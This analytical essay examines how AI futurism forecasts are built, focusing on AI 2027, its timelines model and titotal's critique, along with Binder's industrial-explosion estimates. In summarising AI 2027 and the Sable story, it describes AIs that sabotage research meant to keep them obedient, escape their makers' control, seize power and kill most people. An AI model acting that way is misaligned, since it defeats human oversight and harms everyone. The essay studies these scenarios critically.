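Hanson worked out what copied minds would do to an economy. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, want people to do the same for particular technologies. The essay, published in July in an Epoch AI newsletter as their own view rather than Epoch's, begins with a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She predicted that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AIs would soon far surpass human experts once they had automated AI research. But some technologies are harder to make than others no matter who makes them, as a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, and Denain and Ho say hardly anybody has worked out how difficult the spacecraft would be.

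The procedure in the Epoch AI essay has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards.
2. State the assumptions about AI. Each AI might be able to replace a remote worker and need one H100, a common AI chip, to run. The author should also say how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
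3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

One of the three objections the essay answers is that people have already done this kind of work. Denain and Ho reply that most have estimated GDP growth, which may be a poor guide to when a specific technology will arrive. Others have pointed out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that AI-run factories would. The closest work is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether and how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be built. Denain and Ho could name only one public example with explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build.

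They meet the objection that the future is too uncertain with two successes. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. In his equation, a rocket's gain in speed is

*v = u ln(m₀/m₁)*

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m₀* is the mass at launch and *m₁* is the mass when the fuel is gone. To reach 11.2 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth, a rocket with hydrogen-oxygen exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second must start at roughly twelve times its final mass, even before allowing for air resistance and gravity. With gunpowder exhaust at about one kilometre per second, it would have to start at more than 70,000 times its final mass. Tsiolkovsky could therefore recommend liquid fuel and reject gunpowder long before anyone could build the rocket.

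The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites about 19 years early. He described three satellites in fixed positions above the equator that together could relay radio and television to almost the whole world. Denain and Ho warn that they chose these examples to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Both men also had exact laws of motion to work from, and nobody has comparable laws for what a superintelligence can do. Their successes therefore support the third step of the procedure much better than the second.

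The remaining objection is that people can't model a mind far more capable than their own. Denain and Ho answer with a lower bound. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, even if we have no idea how. This is a good argument, because a more capable AI could do whatever a less capable one would have done. But a failure by the expert-level AIs would not prove that smarter ones must fail. The argument also concerns only what the AIs *could* build. It gives no lower bound on the chance of disaster, because smarter AIs might have different aims, or frightened governments might keep them away from factories.

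### When people forget the "if"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that writers and readers rarely remember that the capability was only assumed. In *If and Then* (2007), which discusses nanotechnology and the enhancement of human bodies and minds, he observed that a typical sentence starts by presenting a technology as merely possible and ends by treating it as inevitable, with consequences that need attention now. He called this "foreshortening the conditional".

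One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But this easily turns into a claim that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder, though nobody has shown that the treatment is possible. Another example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, it might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Nordmann objected that people read "if present trends continue" as an assurance that they will.

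He contrasted this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He also argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that spending time on implausible futures leaves less for technologies that already affect people.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She thinks people should concentrate on what is most valuable, which needn't be what is current or most likely. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very improbable.

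Roache answers the charge of waste well, but her answer makes Nordmann's other point more important. Anyone who weighs a terrible outcome by its probability needs to know that probability, and people lose track of it when they start treating an assumption as a fact.

Past cases support both views. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, describe how the Human Genome Project set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. Doctors' hopes for personalised medicine by 2010 proved far too optimistic, but the early work on these questions still helped to produce guidelines and laws. But the fear of "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that would turn the whole world into more of themselves, probably took attention from better questions. It dominated public ideas of nanotechnology while researchers had to deal with the possible toxicity of real nanoparticles. Eric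 Drexler, who had introduced the scenario, came to wish he had never coined the term.

Whether it is legitimate to assume a capability also depends on the kind of question. *Speculating about technology in ethics*, an article from the Oxford Martin School, discusses whether surgeons should have to take a hypothetical, perfectly safe pill that cures tiredness. We may learn something about duty from the answer, but it gives a hospital little practical guidance because real pills have side effects.

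Nordmann's own example from AI is less convincing now. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well be false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. His conclusion needed only a chance too large to ignore, but Nordmann accused him of treating the two possibilities as equally likely merely because neither was certain. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible", and few people who follow AI would call it that now. His advice to examine the premise before debating the consequences was sound, but he didn't examine this premise closely enough.

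### An argument for the growth premise

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he argues that no one has given good reason to expect it to improve itself until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. Such growth would be extraordinary, so he wants extraordinary evidence before giving it much credence.

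He has four further reasons for doubt. First, good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Second, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, making every other step instantaneous makes the program only ten times faster. Third, physical limits constrain progress, such as the heat that a chip can bear. Fourth, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in tasks such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding.

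Thorstad uses population to show how growth trends can mislead. The population rose so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous model from 1960 implied it would be infinite by 2026 if the trend continued, which it did not. He makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person, helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that even if this is right, it describes one moment early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

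These are good reasons to doubt growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but they have less force against a superintelligence that is only somewhat more capable than the best humans. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and a superintelligence of this kind might need no more than that. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. His evidence from chess also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Every 400 points on the usual rating scale multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds.

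Thorstad's critique makes an intelligence explosion seem much less likely, but it doesn't make a billion expert-level AIs seem less likely. A scenario that needs only those AIs can therefore remain plausible.

### Conclusions hidden in definitions

The answer depends largely on what "superintelligence" means. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines follows almost directly from his definition, which covers *all* intellectual activities. If a writer uses "intelligence" in the broader of Vinding's two senses, the ability to achieve goals in general, the claim that a superintelligence could defeat every army is true by definition and tells us nothing. Denain and Ho recognise this problem when they say that the difficulty of a technology matters "unless AIs can do more or less anything".

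Building more capability into the definition of superintelligence makes the conclusion more certain but the premise less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AI that outperforms the best experts, a 20% chance that such AI could overcome all human opposition, and a 50% chance that AI able to do so would cause a disaster. If disaster requires overcoming that opposition, its probability by this route is 50% × 20% × 50%, or 5%. Changing the definition of superintelligence from AI that outperforms the best experts to AI that can overcome all human opposition raises the chance of disaster given superintelligence from 10% to 50%, but it lowers the chance of superintelligence from 50% to 10%, so the probability of disaster is still 5%.

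The mistake is to multiply the 50% chance of expert-level AI by the 50% chance of disaster from unstoppable AI and get 25%. Writers can easily do this when the same word covers both kinds of AI. For instance, a survey may ask researchers about AI that matches human workers, and a writer may then apply their answer to AI that nobody could stop.

### When the assumption is harmless

An author who assumes a capability should describe it precisely enough for readers to recognise an AI that has it. "Godlike" is too vague, but an argument can start from "can replace a remote worker and runs on one H100".

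The assumption also needs bounds. Hanson assumed that ems could not be redesigned much, which ruled out many easy answers to awkward questions. Assumed growth needs bounds too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) accepts that a model in which ability becomes infinite on a certain date may describe part of an intelligence explosion well, but he expects something outside the model to dominate before that date.

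An author who assumes a capability should also vary the assumption. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest change to Hanson's premises that would radically change the outcome, such as one that makes the lives of ems (emulated brains) precious or slows the economy down. Denain and Ho ask how much sooner AIs would develop nanotechnology if they worked at a hundred times human speed. If they would finish only slightly sooner, the bottleneck is somewhere else, perhaps in experiments or materials. If a small change reverses the conclusion, readers should know that before they rely on it.

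Finally, the conclusion has to state the assumption it depends on and how probable that assumption is. Hanson did this when he estimated a 30% chance that his analysis would be useful if his assumptions held, and a 10% chance overall. Quoting only the 30% would make his analysis sound three times as likely to be useful as he claimed.

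## Does a detailed story inform, or only persuade?

A scenario contains dozens of "ifs" where a conditional claim contains one, because its author has to decide who builds the machine, what its goals are, who notices and how they respond. Each new detail gives readers something to check. It also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written, although people often find a detailed story easier to believe.

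AI 2027 is a good case for studying how a detailed story informs and how it persuades. It was meant to be accurate, the modelling behind its dates was published, and its website attracted almost a million visitors within weeks.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of superintelligence in dated episodes that begin in mid-2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster. The team wrote one period at a time, each time asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and the foreword credits him with "the fun parts of the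 story". The team members say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they hope the events they depict never happen.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. China pools its researchers, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a new model, Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times normal speed. Research becomes only four times as fast, because coding was not the only bottleneck. Within about a year of automating coding, the company has a superintelligence.

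Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it obedient. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. The AIs build successors that share their goals, spread through business and government, and direct a rapid industrial build-up. In 2030, when they no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer kind of AI. That AI turns out to be loyal, but a few people may end up with a great deal of power.

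In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland said that he and his co-authors chose what seemed most likely for the main points, such as the AIs' disloyalty and the government's involvement. They then added details that they knew to be improbable, such as the exact goal that the AIs develop, which had a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Lifland put the chance that disloyal AIs would kill everyone below 50%, since keeping people alive would take so few of their resources. The biological weapon, which may be all that a reader remembers, is therefore one of the less certain parts of the story.

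Choosing the most likely event every month would not have solved this problem. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't. But the chance of at least one such event in five years is 1 − 0.97^60, or 84%. A story in which every month goes as expected would therefore have unrealistically few surprises, and Lifland thought AI 2027 probably still had too few.

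### The most likely year and the median year

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors use "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The year 2027 was roughly their mode, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing, were later. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Footnotes* gives a range from 2028 to 2035.

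The most likely year and the median year can differ a lot when the possible dates stretch far into the future. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though this person thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

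*AI 2027* first explained in a footnote that 2027 was the most likely year (the mode) in its forecast, not the median. The explanation was moved to the foreword in November 2025 after much confusion. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, criticizes newspapers for comparing the old mode with new estimates of a different kind. One *Guardian* headline read "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but the fair comparison is between a median of 2028 in April 2025 and one of December 2030 in January 2026. By April 2026 he had moved his forecasts earlier again.

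AI 2027 made the newspapers' mistake easy by putting its most likely year in the title and the qualification in small print. Lifland conceded to AXRP that the name was one reason so many people fixed on the date.

### What the storytelling adds

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus approves of alarming people about AI but says that AI 2027 does it with narrative technique where it should use forecasting. A novelist, Ewan Morrison, helped him spot these devices. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies produce training data, and readers learn that it is "getting smarter every day". The story soon moves to the White House, where officials discuss Agent-3. Readers see important people take the machine seriously, but they don't learn how anyone could build it.

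This is a fair criticism of the steps between one AI and the next. "AI 2027" names two techniques behind Agent-3 and explains both in appendices. One lets an AI think in its own internal signals instead of written words, and the other trains it on the results of its own most laborious work. But "AI 2027" had no evidence that these techniques would produce a superhuman coder by March 2027. Marcus was less convincing when he doubted that AI would soon help much with AI research. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times faster, though they may well have exaggerated.

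Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that five research supplements make *AI 2027* more than a "cool story". They cover computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates coding, the AIs' goals, and security. Some of this work shaped the plot. Lifland told AXRP that the team took the computing figures from one supplement and chose the AIs' goal from a list in another. But the supplements on timelines and later progress mostly explained what the authors already believed, because changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. One of the authors told a reader, under a forum version of *AI 2027*, that they had formed their views and nearly finished writing before the most important graph in the timelines supplement existed.

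So the research did not produce the year in the title, though it did change the authors' forecasts. Early versions of the timelines model helped move Lifland's median for AGI from 2035 to 2032, and a related argument moved Kokotajlo's from 2027 to 2028, but the story kept its original date.

### Why detail is convincing

Marcus was reminded of Linda, a fictional woman in a 1983 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who worried about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable than the first. Yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky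 and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Experts make this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate should have been lower because it required an additional event, but it was more than three times as high.

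The result shows only that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent. People usually conclude that the story fooled the second group, but the first group's estimate may have been too low. An analyst who hadn't thought of an invasion had overlooked one way relations might break down. If they then read a good story about one, they should raise their estimate of a breakdown, and they have learned something. It would be a mistake, though, to think that a breakdown caused by an invasion is more likely than a breakdown from any cause.

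Kahneman and Tversky had suggested in 1982 why stories have this power. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it happening, a habit they called the simulation heuristic. In one of their examples, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was delayed and left just five minutes before they arrived. Both men missed their flights, but 96% of people thought Tees would be more upset. It is easier to imagine the car arriving five minutes sooner than half an hour sooner.

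Judging how likely something is by how easily it can be imagined can also make people too sceptical. In 1985, the psychologist Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease said to be spreading on their campus, and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to get it, while those who struggled to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A superintelligence is much harder to picture than a headache, so someone who rejects the idea because they can't imagine how it would happen may be making the same mistake as someone who believes it because they have read AI 2027.

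Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting political experts' forecasts, found clearer evidence that scenarios can push estimates too high. In experiments he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists considered several possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and worked through detailed ways each could happen. Exactly one of these futures had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercise they added up to more. The most open-minded experts inflated their estimates most, because they could find something plausible in almost every story.

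Unlike the Istanbul result, a total above 100% proves that at least one estimate is too high. Readers of AI scenarios can check their own estimates the same way. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to an AI takeover, 40% to a prosperous future with superintelligence, and 30% to a long stall in AI progress. These add up to 120%, so dividing each by 1.2 gives about 42%, 33% and 25%. AI 2027 doesn't encourage this check, because progress is extremely fast in both of its endings and neither includes a stall.

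Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply the conjunction fallacy to stories about AI and war, and warn that the more events such a story contains, the more likely it will seem. They add that a frightening scenario can make people stop thinking about its probability. Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for counts instead of percentages partly corrects the fallacy. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group a higher number. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% did. A reader could likewise ask in how many of a hundred futures AI takes over, and in how many of those it does so by 2030 after a Chinese theft.

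### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a story has six steps, and each is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^6, or 26%, so a reader who finds every step convincing should still expect the story to be wrong. The result depends heavily on the probability of each step. At 95% a step, the story has a 74% chance, and at 50% it has less than 2%.

Marcus did a similar calculation for the darker ending. He supposed that it required eight things to happen, gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.05^8, or about four in a hundred billion. He called the 5% generous and concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

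Marcus's calculation is seriously flawed because it treats the steps as independent, when the same facts about AI affect several of them. Lifland pointed out on AXRP that if AI automates coding within a year, that suggests progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people thought, so the steps from there to superintelligence are likely to be quick as well. If the first of Marcus's eight steps has a 5% chance and each of the others is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 1%, which is still small but about 270 million times his figure.

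Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Splitting the path to an outcome into enough stages, and slightly underestimating the chance of passing each, can make almost any outcome look impossible. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong. But the method was flawed, because a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown unexpected strength, which should raise the chance of surviving the later ones.

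Marcus also confused getting the dates wrong with getting the events wrong. He wrote that if good AI research agents arrived late, everything after them would be delayed. That would make the dates wrong, but people could still lose control of AI some years later.

The outcome can also be more likely than any one story about it. The six-step story fails to come true 74% of the time, but suppose that in half of those cases events reach the same ending by another route. The chance of the ending is then 26% plus half of 74%, or 63%. Alexander says that removing one step, the AIs' extraordinary skill at persuasion, would change little. Lifland likewise treats the biological weapon as one method among many available to AIs that already run everything.

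This reply has limits. The 63% depends on an assumption about the other routes, and showing that those routes exist takes as much argument as the original story. Good endings can also come about in many ways. And every version of AI 2027's darker ending requires AIs with goals that conflict with ours, and people who give them power or fail to stop them from taking it. If the case for either step is weak, a long list of possible weapons doesn't make up for it. A critic does better to examine these shared steps than to multiply the probabilities of all the details.

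### The curve behind the date

The most thorough criticism of AI 2027 came from a computational physicist who writes online as titotal. It covered only the timelines model, which estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding that the best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply.

One version of AI 2027's model extends a trend measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds a given share of the time. The model uses the horizon for 80% success and starts it at 15 minutes in 2025. The horizon would grow exponentially if its doubling time stayed constant, but AI 2027 gives about 45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than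 the one before.

Even an endless series of such doublings takes a limited time. The total is 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which comes to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. If *H₀* is the starting horizon, *T* is the time the first doubling takes, and each doubling is shorter by a fraction *a*, then after a time *t* the horizon is

*H(t) = H₀(1 − at/T)^(ln 2/ln(1 − a))*

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when *at* equals *T*. With the authors' figures, the horizon is about 38 hours after two years, about two million years after 44 months, and infinite a month later.

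As titotal pointed out, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. A horizon of a nanosecond would become infinite on the same day. A Reddit user tried the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. The date depends instead on how long the first doubling takes and on how much less time each doubling takes than the last, which the model sets at 10%. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after only 30. The authors varied other quantities between runs of the model but used exactly 10% every time, so their published spread of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

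METR's eleven data points were too few to settle the matter. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the period with data, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Titotal also found that the model implied AI was already speeding up research far more than one of the forecasters believed. In a second version of the model, the forecasters had typed in their own dates for a stage that appeared to rest on a curve fitted to benchmark scores. A graph that the authors shared widely as a picture of their forecast did not come from the model. In that graph, each doubling took 15% less time than the last.

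The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits "a few outright errors", including a bug that had made the predicted date nine months too early. After the corrections, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland also let the 10% vary in a revised model.

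They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because it could finish anything a person could. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, the doublings must speed up at some point. They add that someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-thousand-year one. Titotal replied that long tasks may be harder for AI to learn, because there are far fewer examples to learn from.

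The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the doublings had begun to speed up in 2025, or by how much, and the date depends on both. Lifland told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations were having to choose the shape of the curve and that people disagree wildly about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need.

The group has since changed its main method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" and gives more weight to coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. The group assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months and that replacement would come at an uplift of about 20. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.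 If replacement requires an uplift of 32 instead, it comes only four months later. This is an improvement on the earlier method, in which one small percentage determined the forecast. But the present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and starting from there would take more than 44 months.

The authors defend the original model by saying that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. This is true if readers know how much of the answer came from the vibes. In 2025 they could not easily tell, because a polished website presented the authors' own judgements as the results of simulations. Titotal's criticism of the date therefore stands, but it does not affect much of the rest of AI 2027. In the corrected model, superhuman coders still had a substantial chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and titotal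 did not examine the events the story describes after their arrival.

### What the detail is good for

A detailed story is easier to check than a vague prediction. AI 2027 forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on a well-known coding test. Anyone could look up the results, and Marcus can hold the forecast to its dates only because it included them. Its authors have also compared the whole story with events, and in 2026 they estimated that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace it described.

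Readers can check the less important predictions in AI 2027 first. A correct forecast of test scores in 2025 is some evidence that its writers understand current AI, but it is very little evidence about whether a much more capable AI would sabotage its makers, or how a president would respond. AI 2027 acknowledges in an appendix that its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, when nearly all the alarming events take place.

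Writing a detailed story can also teach its writers something. Lifland and his co-authors wanted a hopeful ending in which the world survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months. They tried for some time but could not make it believable, because it required too much cooperation between governments. The ending they published depends on luck, as Lifland admitted on AXRP. Another team might have thought of a believable version, so their failure doesn't prove that no such future is possible. But it does suggest to anyone who favours a longer pause that cooperation between governments is the part of the plan that needs the most work.

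Montgomery and Nelson describe a similar benefit from Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that hospitals could not take in a rush of patients and that state and federal officials would clash. Those problems would matter in many epidemics, even if no one ever attacked with smallpox. They also cite a warning about planners who keep imagining the same scenario. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began with a surprise attack, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping weapons ready to fire at once, which made an accidental war more likely.

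One remedy is to have several detailed stories by people who disagree. AI 2027 offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. Titotal wrote one called "Slopworld" but said it was not a forecast. AI 2027 is still the starting point for many people who want to picture the arrival of superintelligence. Montgomery and Nelson warn that planners who work from a single scenario tend to anchor on it, so their later estimates stay too close to it.

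## Could a superintelligence build what the scenarios say, in the time they allow?

In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AIs stop relying on people once they have enough robots, factories and power stations of their own. Stories like this usually contain little detail about how an AI would get them, and some authors think that detail is unnecessary.

A chess novice can predict that a grandmaster will beat another novice, even though he can't predict the grandmaster's moves. If he could, he would play as well as she does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They say that nobody can know in advance how it would defeat humanity, but that this doesn't make the result uncertain. The book also tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers' control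 and takes over the world, as an example of how this could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real events to follow the story.

Understanding AI's review *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* divides the book's argument into three steps: people are on course to build superhuman AI, the AI will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure it uses that power well. The chess argument supports the second step. A mistake in the Sable story doesn't refute that step, since there may be other routes to power, but the story can't do much to support it either.

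The chess argument works because both players start with the same pieces and skill usually decides the game. A grandmaster who starts without her queen and both rooks may well lose to a decent club player, and at noughts and crosses the cleverest person in the world can't beat a careful child. We need to know the game and the starting position before we can say how much intelligence helps. Even when the grandmaster is certain to win, we can't predict from her skill alone how many moves she will need. The chess argument might show who would win a conflict with a superintelligence, but it can't show that the machine would have its factories by 2030.

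### Transport, supply chains and secrecy

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) objects that the physical world is not a chessboard, yet extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the physical events. Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, has nonetheless always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans.

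Kaveh's main example is AI 2027, in which an AI called Consensus-1 wants to cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and has built so much by 2030 that people are in its way. Kaveh argues that writers imagine this kind of project to be like hacking a computer. A machine civilisation would need enormous amounts of material, which ships and trucks take a long time to move. Nobody could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, however intelligent they were. An AI preparing a worldwide operation would also have to keep anyone from noticing.

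These are the right things to ask about, but "a long time" could mean three years or fifty, and AI 2027 fails only if the build-up takes much longer than it does in the story. The objection about secrecy is strongest against an AI that has to build its factories in hiding. In AI 2027, businesses and governments already rely on the AIs, so the factories can be built openly and the AIs have to hide only what they intend to do with them.

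### An economy that makes its own workers

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tries to quantify the build-up in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI could also operate robots. His method is close to the one in the Epoch AI essay on how hard particular technologies would be to build, but he applies it to a whole economy. He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so a more capable AI could presumably build at least as fast.

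Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. The price is plausible for mass production, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But full-size humanoids still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). A $200,000 robot would take about nine months to pay for itself.

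The six-week figure also doesn't measure how fast the number of robots could double. It uses a price that holds only if mines, steelworks and robot factories already exist, and a wage that holds only if millions of other robots aren't competing for the same work. The calculation shows why people would invest in robots, but to estimate how fast robots could multiply, Binder had to include everything that goes into making them.

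He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, Leontief used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

A small example shows how the tables give a growth rate. Suppose one machine in a factory can make one new machine a year, but the factory needs electricity, and the power station needs a machine too. Two machines then produce one more each year, so the stock can grow by 50% a year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth when many industries supply one another. In matrix form, the condition is

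*x = Ax + Dx + gKx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* gives the inputs that each unit of output uses up, *D* the equipment it wears out, *K* the equipment it requires, and *g* is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes goes into making other things, replacing old equipment or adding new equipment.

Using 2017 data on about 400 American industries, Binder found that an automated economy could grow at a maximum rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours and 0.79 if they run almost continuously. The doubling time is *ln 2/g*, where *g* is the growth rate, so the economy would double in about 15 months or 11 months, respectively. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If the owners of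 an automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double about every 20 months.

Binder also tested some of his assumptions and found that if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years at present working hours. Most ores would get more expensive to mine as the best deposits ran out, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years to double.

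The assumption about computing is less certain than this suggests. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion operations a second, so one $425,000 server could replace more than a hundred workers. But the highest plausible estimate is about 10,000 times the lowest. If the AI needed a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, a server would replace about one worker. Binder accepts that very inefficient AI could slow growth a lot, but expects its costs to fall quickly.

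### Starting from today's factories

These growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, steelworks, machine shops and power stations. The United States has a lot of restaurants and offices and hardly any autonomous robots, so Binder also estimated how long the shift to such an economy would take.

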